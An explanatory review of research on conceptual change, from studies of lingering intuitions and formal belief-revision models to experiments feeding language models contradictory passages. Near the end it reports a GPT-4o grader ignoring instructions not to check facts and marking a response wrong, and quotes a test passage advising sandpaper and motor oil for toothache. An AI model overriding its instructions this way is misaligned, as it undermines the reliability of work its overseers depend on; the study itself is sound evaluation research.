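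Later studies found the same pattern in other groups. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the statements to 104 young adults and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The delay averaged 0.36 seconds for the young adults and 0.69 seconds for the older ones. Older adults answered more slowly overall, so the delay rose only from roughly 10 to 12 per cent of the average answering time. It still persisted after four more decades of living with the scientific idea.

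The older group included ten science professors, whose delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who were not professors. Shtulman and Harrington describe the delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. With only ten scientists, however, the study could easily have missed a real reduction of a third. The professors also answered questions on all ten subjects, including some outside their own fields, such as optics for psychologists and geologists. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill matched the questions more closely to people's expertise by testing biology professors at Yale, who were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. Expertise does not seem to abolish the delay, but it may reduce it.

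Other researchers have found a similar effect outside science. Barlev (2015), in *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs*, used statements about God on which Christian teaching either matches or contradicts ordinary intuitions about people. Barlev concluded that believers keep these intuitions alongside their religious ideas, and that the intuitions interfere with those ideas.

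### Other explanations of the delay

A slow answer shows that a statement was hard to judge, which could have many causes. For example, the students may never have learned the science. They got only half of the conflicting statements about mechanics right, and slightly fewer of those about evolution, which is no better than chance. If students never learned the scientific idea, the fact that they hold the old one is not evidence that the two coexist. Shtulman and Valcarcel found that the delays remained when they counted only correct answers, but some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. Their evidence is more convincing on subjects that students knew better, such as physiology.

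The conflicting statements may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to intuition. It takes more thought to see that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 than to see that 12/13 is greater than 1/13, and fractions had the longest delay in both studies. "Intelligence is heritable" and "Being depressed can make a person sick" need more qualification than "Hair color is heritable". Someone who had never held a false theory might therefore still hesitate over the conflicting statements.

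Another rival explanation is that people are slow to say that mushrooms are alive simply because they hear "alive" less often with "mushroom" than with "tiger". Most people will agree that cows drink milk, for instance, because they associate cows with milk, not because they have a mistaken theory of cows. In *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, Shtulman and Legare (2020) tested this with 134 undergraduates. They compared the students' speed and accuracy on each statement with how often its words occur together and how well its subject fits an intuitive theory. The intuitive theory of life, for example, treats things that move by themselves as alive. Both measures predicted performance, but those based on theories explained three to five times as much of the variation. Word associations are therefore part of the explanation, but probably a minor part.

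Teaching should shorten the delay if lack of knowledge causes it, but in two experiments it appeared to improve only accuracy. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. The tutorial explained the science and addressed misconceptions, such as the idea that only things that move are alive. The students judged statements about both topics before and after the tutorial. On the topic they had studied, their accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The delay shrank from 138 to 101 milliseconds overall, but it shrank just as much on the topic they had not studied, apparently because they were getting used to the task. In another experiment, with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams between the statements also improved accuracy without making answers faster.

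These results fit coexistence well. The tutorial seems to have helped students choose the scientific answer without preventing the intuitive one from coming to mind. But a seven-minute tutorial wouldn't make algae as familiar as frogs. If some of the delay comes from unfamiliar examples, that part would remain afterward too.

Shtulman and Valcarcel's theory predicts more conflict in topics where people give up their intuitions later in life, a prediction that should help to separate these explanations. They reported average delays of 0.51 seconds for these topics and 0.38 for the others, but the times they give for each topic average 0.30 and 0.38 seconds respectively, which is the opposite pattern. The young adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study also had a slightly shorter delay in the later topics (0.32 seconds, compared with 0.41). The data therefore don't show that recently abandoned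 ideas interfere more than ideas abandoned in early childhood.

### Brain scans and Alzheimer's disease

Brain imaging offers some independent support. Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein showed people films of two balls of different sizes falling. Some participants correctly judged it natural for the balls to fall at the same rate and unnatural for the larger one to fall faster. As they watched the films, these participants had increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to detect errors and conflicts. Physics experts show similar activity when they look at electric circuits that seem right but could not work. One would expect this activity if they were suppressing an old idea. But the region is also active in many other difficult tasks, so a scan can't show which ideas are in conflict, or whether an old idea causes the difficulty at all.

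Alzheimer's patients provide more striking evidence because they state the old ideas openly. Like young children, patients in a study by Zaitchik and Solomon tended to judge that the sun and wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not. Healthy people of the same age did not make these mistakes. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found that patients were also more likely than healthy older adults to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water. The patients were under no time pressure, so haste can't explain their answers.

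The patients may have kept their childhood ideas all along, and the disease may have removed the knowledge that normally holds these ideas back. Or they may have formed the ideas again from what they could see, since the sun appears to move across the sky and trees stand still. Shtulman and Harrington similarly suggest that in healthy adults, everyday experience and phrases such as "sunrise" and "warm coat" may keep reinforcing intuitive theories. An idea that people can easily rebuild would be as hard to eliminate as one they never lost. The warehouse experiments suggest that false ideas can also persist without such reinforcement, since nothing in the readers' surroundings reminded them of the paint. However, those readers answered questions soon after reading the story.

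### Whether conceptual change means replacement

The experiments support much of what the interviews suggested about resistance. CP and SL, the student and the tutor who assimilated relativity, reinterpreted what they had read. Other learners rejected a finding or kept it separate from their ideas about the real world, responses that Posner and colleagues had also described. The benefit of adding an explanation also fits the theory's claim that people need another conception to move to, as well as dissatisfaction with their current one. The experiments do not show that all four of the theory's conditions are necessary, since the refutation studies did not vary them one at a time.

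The experimental results conflict with the theories about what happens to the old concept. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, argue that all the dominant models of conceptual change assume that the old concept ceases to exist. Chi says that students reclassify electric current as a process, and Vosniadou says that children reinterpret their assumptions about the ground. In both accounts, the new concept is a transformed version of the old one. If Shtulman and Lombrozo are right, learners often end up with both concepts. Their paper mentions a study in which adults' estimates of the distances between cities around the world fitted a flat Earth better than a round one. Flat maps may partly explain this, but these adults had presumably known for decades that the Earth is a sphere.

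Knowledge in pieces explains coexistence more easily, because diSessa never expected the old intuitions to disappear. Shtulman and Harrington prefer the view that whole theories survive, because the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject area, and because they think it would be a stretch to call scientists' beliefs fragmented. Neither argument is decisive, since separate intuitions could affect many concepts in the same subject area, and a physicist may have a coherent theory of heat and still feel that a coat is warm. The timing data show that something conflicts with the scientific answer, but not how it is organised. Shtulman and Lombrozo describe such data as indirect evidence and accept that the conflict could come from elements smaller than concepts.

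Coexistence is easier to establish when people openly endorse both ideas. Legare and Gelman asked Sesotho-speaking adults in South Africa what might have caused an imaginary person's AIDS. Most accepted both biological causes, such as unprotected sex, and supernatural ones, such as witchcraft, although they understood well how the disease spreads. Some people reconcile the two by saying that a virus caused the illness and witchcraft explains why this particular person caught it. By contrast, someone who hesitates before agreeing that the Earth goes around the Sun doesn't believe that the Sun goes around the Earth, and will say so if they have another second to think.

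For this reason, belief revision can be complete even when the old concept survives. Posner and colleagues defined accommodation as replacing or reorganising central concepts, and the evidence counts more against replacement than against reorganisation. A student who has learned to rely on the tilt explanation has reorganised their ideas about the seasons, even if "closer means hotter" still comes to mind first. A test that detects the old idea therefore can't show that teaching has failed. Shtulman and Young go further and suggest that teachers should treat conflict between the two ideas as a sign of success, because only someone who has learned the science has both.

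## Formal models of how beliefs and concepts change

When an ammeter reading contradicts a pupil's theory, the pupil may blame the ammeter. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much reason they already had to trust the ammeter and the theory. Interviews and classroom experiments seldom measure either, but formal models of belief make both explicit. Because these models represent beliefs as sentences, networks or probabilities, they can apply to a pupil, a scientist or a computer program.

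### The AGM theory

The dominant logical theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which already contains everything that follows from it logically. Nobody works out all the consequences of what they think, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing. Three operations change it:

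- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences to stop p from following.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Revising by p amounts to making room for p and then adding it. In symbols, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". Revision should obey six basic postulates, in which Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X:

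| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The person ends up believing the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | They add nothing except p and what follows from it and their old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, they give nothing up |
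| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | They do not end up contradicting themselves |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Behind the postulates is the idea of minimal change: people should give up beliefs only when they have to, and then as few as possible. Suppose someone believes d, that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons. They also believe that if d is true, then s is true, where s says that the whole Earth has summer at the same time. They believe s only because it follows from these two beliefs. Now they learn that s is false, because Australia has winter in July. They can respond in three ways:

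- They keep d and drop the link between d and s. Distance causes the seasons, and Australia is an exception.
- They keep the link and drop d. Since the link and the new fact together imply that d is false, they now reject the distance theory.
- They drop both, and no longer have an opinion about what causes the seasons.

All three responses satisfy all six postulates, so Jill, who suggested that Australia might have "weird seasons", broke none of them. The theory cannot represent a contradiction that someone fails to notice, as William did, because K contains every consequence of a person's beliefs.

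To choose between the responses, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are for inquiry and for deciding what to do. When a person can't keep both of two beliefs, they give up the less entrenched one. The ranking must follow certain rules. For example, if p implies q, q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and keep p. Gärdenfors thought that laws of nature should usually outrank single facts because they explain more. Someone who believes the distance theory sees it as a law of this kind, so the principle protects this misconception as well as good science.

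### When new information should not win

Success is the most controversial of the six postulates. It requires a person to believe whatever they are told, however unlikely, so a pupil who decides that the ammeter is broken violates it. Logicians have therefore developed forms of revision without it. In credibility-limited revision, the person accepts a new sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible ones, and otherwise changes nothing. In selective revision, they accept only part of the information. The child who hears that the Earth is a sphere and concludes that it is a flat disc has done something similar, by accepting that the Earth is round but not that it is a sphere.

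The Recovery postulate for contraction requires that if someone gives up p and then accepts p again, all their original beliefs return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter, which is unreasonable because the source said only that she had a child.

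One remedy is to use a belief base, a smaller set containing only what the person believes independently. All other beliefs are derived from the base and are dropped when they lose their support. In the example, "she had a son" and "she had a daughter" are in the base, and neither returns when the reader learns that there was a child. Belief bases also distinguish people who agree now but will disagree later. Two pupils may both believe the distance theory and that July is warm in Sydney, but one read about Sydney in a brochure and the other worked it out from the theory. If both give up the theory, only the first still has a reason to believe that July is warm there.

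Researchers have turned some of these postulates into tests for language models, though whether a model ought to obey them is a separate question.

### Plausibility orderings

The AGM postulates set conditions that a revision must meet, but they don't explain why one person drops the distance theory and another keeps it. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* starts instead from how plausible a person finds each way the world could be. Its plausibility measure, Pl, assigns every set of possibilities a place in an ordering. The measure's main rule is that a set is at least as plausible as any of its subsets: if A ⊆ B, then Pl(A) ≤ Pl(B). A person believes a claim when they find it more plausible than its negation.

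One simple kind of plausibility measure gives each possibility a degree of surprise. Zero means unsurprising, and a claim is as surprising as the least surprising possibility in which it is true. Here are two people's rankings:

| Possibility | Ana's surprise | Ben's surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance causes the seasons, and the whole Earth has summer together | 0 | 0 |
| Distance causes the seasons, but Australia is an exception | 1 | 2 |
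| Something else causes the seasons, and Australia's are reversed | 2 | 1 |
| Something else causes the seasons, and the whole Earth has summer together | 3 | 3 |

Ana and Ben start with the same beliefs, because only the first possibility is unsurprising to either of them. When they learn about Australia, they cross out the first and last rows. Ana's least surprising remaining possibility is that Australia is an exception, so she keeps the distance theory. Ben's is that something else causes the seasons, so he gives it up. A test of their beliefs alone before the lesson would have found no difference between them.

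Conditioning means ruling out possibilities and leaving the rest in the same order. Friedman and Halpern argue that it captures the idea of minimal change. It also leaves each person with a complete ranking of the remaining possibilities to use the next time new information contradicts their beliefs. The basic AGM postulates cover one revision at a time and do not determine how entrenched the remaining beliefs are afterwards.

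Lombardi and colleagues separate plausibility from belief, but Friedman and Halpern define believing a claim as finding it more plausible than its negation. Under this definition, nobody can believe two explanations that exclude each other. The plausibility ordering may be incomplete, however, so someone who can't say whether the distance theory is more plausible than its negation believes neither.

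### Explanatory coherence

Explanation mattered a great deal in the experiments on corrections. In AGM, explanatory power can make a belief more entrenched, but neither AGM nor a plausibility ordering records which claims explain which. The philosopher Paul Thagard built a model around these connections. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out seven principles for deciding which claims hold together:

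- Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these connections are.
- Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
- Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
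- Contradiction: claims that contradict each other incohere.
- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless there is an explanatory connection between them.
- Acceptability: how acceptable a claim is depends on its coherence with all the others, and a hypothesis loses acceptability if much of the relevant evidence remains unexplained.

Thagard's program ECHO turns these principles into a network. Each claim has an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance), which normally starts at 0. Claims that cohere have a link with a positive weight, normally 0.04, and claims that incohere have one with a weight of −0.06. Observations also have a link to a special unit whose activation is always 1. In every round, the program adds up the input to each claim j from its neighbours, multiplying each neighbour's activation by the weight of the link:

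net_j = Σ w_ij · a_i(t).

It then updates the claim's activation:

a_j(t+1) = 0.95 · a_j(t) + net_j · (1 − a_j(t)) if net_j is positive,

a_j(t+1) = 0.95 · a_j(t) + net_j · (a_j(t) + 1) otherwise.

Each claim therefore loses 5 per cent of its activation per round, while its neighbours push that activation towards 1 or −1. An observation's activation starts at 0 and rises to 0.04 after one round and about 0.08 after two.

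For a small version of the seasons case, take two observations: northern summers are warm, and a fire feels hotter from close by. The distance theory and the tilt theory both explain the warm summers, so they compete. A general principle, that things are hotter nearer a source of heat, explains the observation about the fire and also explains why distance should matter. The person then learns that Australia's seasons are reversed, which only the tilt theory explains. Finally, they learn that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, which contradicts the distance theory. With Thagard's standard weights, and running the network afresh at each stage, the activations settle at these values:

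| What the person knows | Distance theory | Tilt theory | Hotter nearer a source of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm northern summers and the fire | 0.49 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Also Australia's seasons | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Also that the Earth is nearest in January | −0.53 | 0.59 | −0.07 |

The fact about Australia makes the tilt theory more plausible than the distance theory but leaves both partly accepted, much as the seventh-graders came to accept that humans are warming the climate without rejecting the solar explanation. The fact about January then rules out the distance theory. The example gives the tilt theory an advantage by treating an explanation with several steps as a single claim.

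In the last column, the principle that things are hotter nearer a source of heat ends up slightly below zero, and so is rejected, even though it is true, because it coheres with a theory that has failed. Thagard regards this tendency as realistic, since scientists have usually accepted or rejected theories as wholes. On diSessa's account, though, a student should keep the intuition and learn where it applies. One more everyday observation, such as a hot stove, would keep the principle's activation above zero.

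Thagard tested how sensitive ECHO was to the chosen weights by running most of his major examples 1,000 times, and found that it performed well as long as the positive weights were small compared with the negative ones. His largest example, the case for Copernicus against Ptolemy, had 143 claims. But in every example, a person had to tell the program which claims explain which. If William never connects Australia with his theory, the network representing him has no link between them, and ECHO can't predict when he will notice the missing connection.

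### Thagard's challenge to belief revision

Thagard also questioned whether theories like AGM can describe conceptual change at all. He treated a person's concepts as a network in which links record that a canary is a kind of bird, that a beak is part of a bird, that canaries are yellow, or that Tweety is a canary. He ranked changes to this network by how radical they are. The mildest are adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") and adding a rule ("whales eat sardines"). Adding parts, kinds and whole new concepts is more radical. Still more radical changes merge two categories or move a concept to a different branch, as Darwin did when he placed humans among the animals. The most radical change, called tree switching, alters the principle that organises the whole classification. Darwin did this too when he classified species by descent instead of form.

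Thagard argued that belief revision can model only the two mildest kinds of conceptual change. The others rearrange many links between concepts at once, which he thought no series of piecemeal changes to sentences could capture.

Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, reply with a system that revises networks of concepts directly. In their system, a network is consistent if it has the right structure. In a consistent hierarchy of kinds, for instance, each concept has only one path to the top. Revising a network involves adding the new piece, filling in any links that follow from it, and then extracting a part of the result that has the right structure.

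Chi's example of electric current shows how this could work. In a student's network, current is a kind of substance. A teacher then tells the student that current is a kind of process, and that substances and processes are separate branches. Two paths now lead up from "current", so the student has to drop one. If the student drops the old link, current moves to the process branch, which is the kind of change that Thagard thought belief revision couldn't model.

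Bozdag and De Benedetto show that their operations satisfy counterparts of the AGM postulates and reproduce every change on Thagard's list except tree switching, which they leave out because it changes how people interpret the network rather than its structure. They agree with Thagard that theories of belief revision that work only with sentences are inadequate for conceptual change, and their own approach succeeds by changing concepts. The teacher still has to supply the category "process", because the system can fit a new concept into the network only after someone has provided it.

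### When a background assumption takes the blame

Probability offers another way to divide the blame when a prediction fails. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.90 to the distance theory and 0.60 to a friend being reliable, and treats the two as independent. The friend says that Australia's seasons are the opposite of those in the north. A reliable friend would say this with a probability of 0.05 if the theory is true and 0.95 if it is false. An unreliable friend might say anything, so the probability is 0.50 either way.

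Bayes' rule tells the person to multiply the prior probability of each combination by the probability of the report, then divide by the total, which is 0.284:

| Theory | Friend | Prior | Probability of the report | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| True | Unreliable | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.63 |
| False | Reliable | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
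| False | Unreliable | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.07 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of about 0.73 for the theory, down from 0.90, and about 0.30 for the friend's reliability, down from 0.60. The report was true and counted strongly against the theory, but its main effect was to halve the person's trust in their friend. The person made no mistake in reasoning. Someone who was certain that the friend was reliable would have lowered the theory's probability to 0.32.

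If two other people, each independently reliable with a probability of 0.60, say the same thing, the theory's probability falls to 0.45 after the second report and to 0.19 after the third.

The same report can also raise one person's trust in the friend and lower another's. Someone who initially gave the distance theory a probability of 0.30 would trust the friend more after hearing about Australia, with trust rising from 0.60 to 0.67.

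Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people keep their beliefs despite so much contrary evidence. Any prediction depends on a central hypothesis, h, together with auxiliary hypotheses, a, such as the reliability of a source or an instrument. When the prediction fails, the failure alone can't show which of them is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which was soon found. One of them, Le Verrier, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

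If an observation d does nothing except rule out h and a being true together, then

P(h | d) = P(h) · (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) · P(h)).

With the figures from the seasons case, confidence in the theory, h, falls from 0.90 to 0.78. If it had started at 0.50, it would have fallen to 0.29. The more confident someone is in the theory relative to the auxiliary hypothesis, the more of the blame falls on the auxiliary.

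The formula assumes that if a is false, some other auxiliary hypothesis fully explains the observation. Gershman argues that this is roughly true of people, who tend to consider only a few alternatives and to expect causes to work every time. Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, and the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The pupils who decided that the two falling blocks must actually weigh the same reasoned similarly.

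Gershman concludes that if people reason like this, resistance to evidence doesn't by itself show that they are irrational, but he says it is unresolved whether people do reason this way. The argument also takes the starting probabilities for granted. Someone with no good reason to be 90 per cent sure of the distance theory can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still end up with an unreasonable belief. Gershman applies the same analysis to conspiracy theorists, who have an auxiliary hypothesis ready for every objection.

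### The cost of changing one's mind

Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025), in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, give another reason why resistance might be rational. Because beliefs depend on one another, changing one means adjusting others, which takes effort. They describe resistance as the result of balancing accuracy against coherence and computational effort, with people adjusting peripheral beliefs before they change the structure of their beliefs.

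The computation required can be enormous. There are 25 ways to connect three variables by cause and effect without loops, and 29,281 ways to connect five. Thagard calculated that turning his Copernicus example into a standard probabilistic network would require 45,348 conditional probabilities. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues conclude that people must be approximating, and model learners who revise their causal beliefs through small local edits. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea, one plank at a time. A learner who makes only small edits could get stuck with the distance theory if every small change made it worse, even though a complete replacement would be better.

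Some experimental evidence suggests that people prefer small repairs. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, gave 119 people three short reports and warned them that the sources might not be valid. One report described Tom W., a tidy, unsympathetic student who didn't enjoy other people's company. The participants then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children, and explained how the two fitted together. Only 8 per cent blamed the report, while 75 per cent added something new, such as that Tom had had a difficult childhood. When the report was about physical events, 60 per cent blamed it. Across all three topics, 37 per cent blamed the report.

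Papakonstantinou and colleagues count an answer as belief updating only if it blamed the report, which seems too strict. The participants had accepted that Tom was training to be a teacher, so they had already given up their predictions about him. Both pieces of information could be true, and a difficult childhood is a reasonable guess at how they fit together. The experiment shows that people readily invent auxiliary hypotheses, but not that they do so to avoid changing their minds.

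Bayesian models are also easy to fit to any result. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* objects that supporters who find a mismatch can always change the prior afterwards or say that the brain only approximates Bayes' rule. Gershman replies that a researcher who measures someone's prior probabilities in advance can predict exactly one result. In the seasons case, that would mean asking people how much they trust the friend before the friend mentions Australia. Someone who then drops that trust to 0.05 after hearing about Australia has lowered it far more than the calculation allows. Studies that measure priors in advance typically find that people use both their priors and the new evidence, but give one or the other too much weight.

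### Where new concepts come from

In the Bayesian calculation, the distance theory lost 0.17 of its probability to "the theory is false", which doesn't explain anything. Enough reports about Australia would make a person almost certain that distance doesn't cause the seasons, but like Angela, they would still need "another picture". Even the figure of 0.95 for a reliable friend's report assumes some idea of what is true if the distance theory is false. If the alternative were that the Sun burns hotter in July, we would have no reason to expect opposite seasons in Australia. Evidence also can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, because it hasn't been assigned one.

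AGM has the same gap, because all its sentences belong to a fixed language. The distance theorist equates July with summer, and can't express the solution if their language has no way to say "summer in the north".

*Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (Li, Bundy and Philalithis, 2022) describes a program that can change the language a theory is written in. In the paper's example, a small database contains the statements that Lily is Victor's mother, that Anna is Victor's mother and that nobody has two mothers. It follows that Lily and Anna are the same person, which is false. The program could delete one of the statements. It could also add a slot to the concept of a mother for the kind of mother, so that Lily becomes Victor's birth mother and Anna his stepmother, and limit the one-mother rule to birth mothers.

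The same repair resolves a contradiction about the seasons. If July is summer, July is winter, and no month has two seasons, then summer is winter. Adding a slot for the hemisphere gives "July is summer in the north" and "July is winter in the south", and the rule against two seasons in a month now applies to each hemisphere separately. This changes what "season" stands for, so it is a conceptual change.

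The program can produce a great many repairs, most of them silly. Li and colleagues rank them by how much each part of the vocabulary contributes to the conclusions that the database supports, so that repairs that keep the useful parts rank higher. They still rely on people to judge which repairs are intuitive. The program can add a slot with two different labels in it, but it has no representation of the fact that the labels stand for hemispheres, or that a tilted axis would explain why there are two.

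Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, take the idea of changing the language further. They argue that a probabilistic model of how someone thinks in one situation is not a theory of mind, just as a single circuit diagram is not the theory of electromagnetism. They compare a theory to a small programming language in which a person can write models of many situations. Three-year-olds who can't yet represent false beliefs would have a language that can't describe them, and would learn to represent them by extending it. Researchers can then state precisely what a child gains, but it is much harder to explain how the child finds the right extension among all the possible ones.

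## Experiments that put contradictory text in a language model's prompt

Text in a prompt can contradict what a language model learned in training, much as the claim that Australia has winter in July can contradict what a person already thinks. Sun and colleagues cite Posner and colleagues, along with Vosniadou and Brewer, for the idea that people settle such conflicts by judging how reasonable the new claim is. They then test whether plausible contradictions affect language models differently from implausible ones.

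The researchers used five fairly small models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B, OLMo2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The number before the "B" is how many billions of weights the model has. In a revised version of the study, they added the December 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Companies have since released stronger models, which may respond differently.

### Contradictions made to fit each model

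The questions come from two existing collections in which each question has at least two acceptable answers, each supported by a passage. Sun and colleagues find out which answer a model already holds by showing it the question with each answer in turn and asking whether that answer is correct. They keep only the questions that the model answers consistently across rewordings, which leaves 7,250 for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B. The scores of different models therefore come from different sets of questions.

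The agreeing text is the passage behind the model's own answer, and the plausible contradiction is the passage behind the other answer. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, writes the implausible contradiction by changing the passage to conflict with common knowledge or logic. For example, one question is about what made the long grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model answers that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid made them, the plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one to a witch's dance party for tiny aliens.

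Each model then did five tasks:

- copy the sentence in the passage that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from memory alone and ignore the passage;
- combine the passage with memory, and report both answers if they differ;
- read an agreeing and a contradicting passage together, and report both answers.

In every task except copying, the model explained its reasoning and chose from four options.

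### Answers from memory and answers from the passage

Contradictions made little difference to copying. They made a great deal of difference when the model had to answer from memory, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| Model | Agreeing text | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
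| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

All six models lost more points to the plausible contradiction than to the implausible one. GPT-5.2 lost about 55 points to the plausible one and 17 to the implausible one. This is the result that best fits the idea that models, like people, respond to plausibility.

The results were less consistent when the task was to answer from the passage alone. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted it, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with it. If plausibility makes a claim easier to accept, models should also have answered more accurately from plausible passages than from implausible ones. Qwen2.5-14B did, with 70 per cent correct for plausible passages and 42 per cent for implausible ones. But Mistral-7B got only 29 per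 cent right with plausible passages and 38 per cent with implausible ones, and OLMo2-7B also did better with the implausible ones.

When the models read two passages together, they all scored higher if the contradicting passage was implausible:

| Model | Agreeing + plausible | Agreeing + implausible |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.3 | 46.3 |
| OLMo2-13B | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.2 | 54.4 |
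| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7 | 66.6 |

Sun and colleagues call this counterintuitive and conclude that models don't always rely more on more plausible text. That conclusion is shaky because these figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit. A model that picks one of the two right options and nothing else earns about 67, so a model could score 60 while hardly ever reporting both sides. Stricter scoring confirms this for four of the open models, which gave exactly the two expected answers for 0.2 to 1.3 per cent of the plausible pairs and 3 to 14 per cent of the implausible ones.

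The scoring also counts the absurd answer as one of the two correct ones, so a model that rejected the witch's party and reported only the boulder would lose marks. The table mostly measures how often a model lists both answers, and a model may list an answer that it would rate as implausible.

### Explanations, repetition and biased judges

In the experiments on people, corrections worked better with an explanation. To test whether this holds for models, Sun and colleagues had a language model expand each plausible passage to explain why the passage's answer was right. For example, one short passage states that many residents of Kodimunai village work in fields such as IT and medicine, which contradicts a model's answer that most of them work in fishing. The longer version adds that education has improved and that nearby cities offer more jobs.

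The explanations made the open models follow the passage more, whether or not the task required it. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 per cent when it had to answer from the passage, and fell from 26 to 4 per cent when it had to answer from memory. The other open models showed the same pattern, except that OLMo2-7B also did slightly worse on the passage task.

An explained passage is also longer, so Sun and colleagues made another version that repeated the short passage until it was about the same length. Repetition helped the models answer from the passage about as much as the explanations did, or more, and interfered less when they had to answer from memory. The remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt. These results complicate the comparison with people, because Kendeou and her colleagues credit the causal links that an explanation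 supplies, and repetition adds none. A model that follows an explained passage may be responding partly to how often the answer appears in the prompt.

Conflicts with memory also matter when researchers use one model to grade another, which they often do to save time. The grader receives a reference answer and checks whether a response matches it. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 responses. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people.

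In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the tested model repeated this advice. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, despite instructions not to check facts. This bias makes its grades a poor measure of whether a model has read a passage correctly.

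Fifty responses are too few to measure the gap precisely. Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 as a grader, but they suspect that stronger models may be even worse graders, and they cite its steep losses on the memory task. In those losses, the prompt overrode the model's memory, whereas a biased grader's memory overrides the prompt. GPT-5.2's 31-point loss on the passage task would be better evidence.

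### How much of the 1982 theory survives

Sun and colleagues first define plausibility broadly, as a willingness to consider an alternative that one understands and finds coherent, fairly simple and workable. This definition includes intelligibility, which Posner and colleagues treated as a separate condition, and coherence, which Lombardi and colleagues distinguish from plausibility. In the experiment, a passage only has to fit common knowledge and obey basic logic to count as plausible.

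The first criterion corresponds to one of the five sources of initial plausibility in the 1982 theory, agreement with other things a person accepts. The other four have no counterpart; for example, nobody checks whether the claim fits the model's standards for a good explanation or solves a problem that the model's own answer leaves unsolved. The theory's conditions of dissatisfaction and fruitfulness have no counterpart either. Most of the questions concern single facts, such as what people in a village do for a living, so a change of answer would be belief revision at most.

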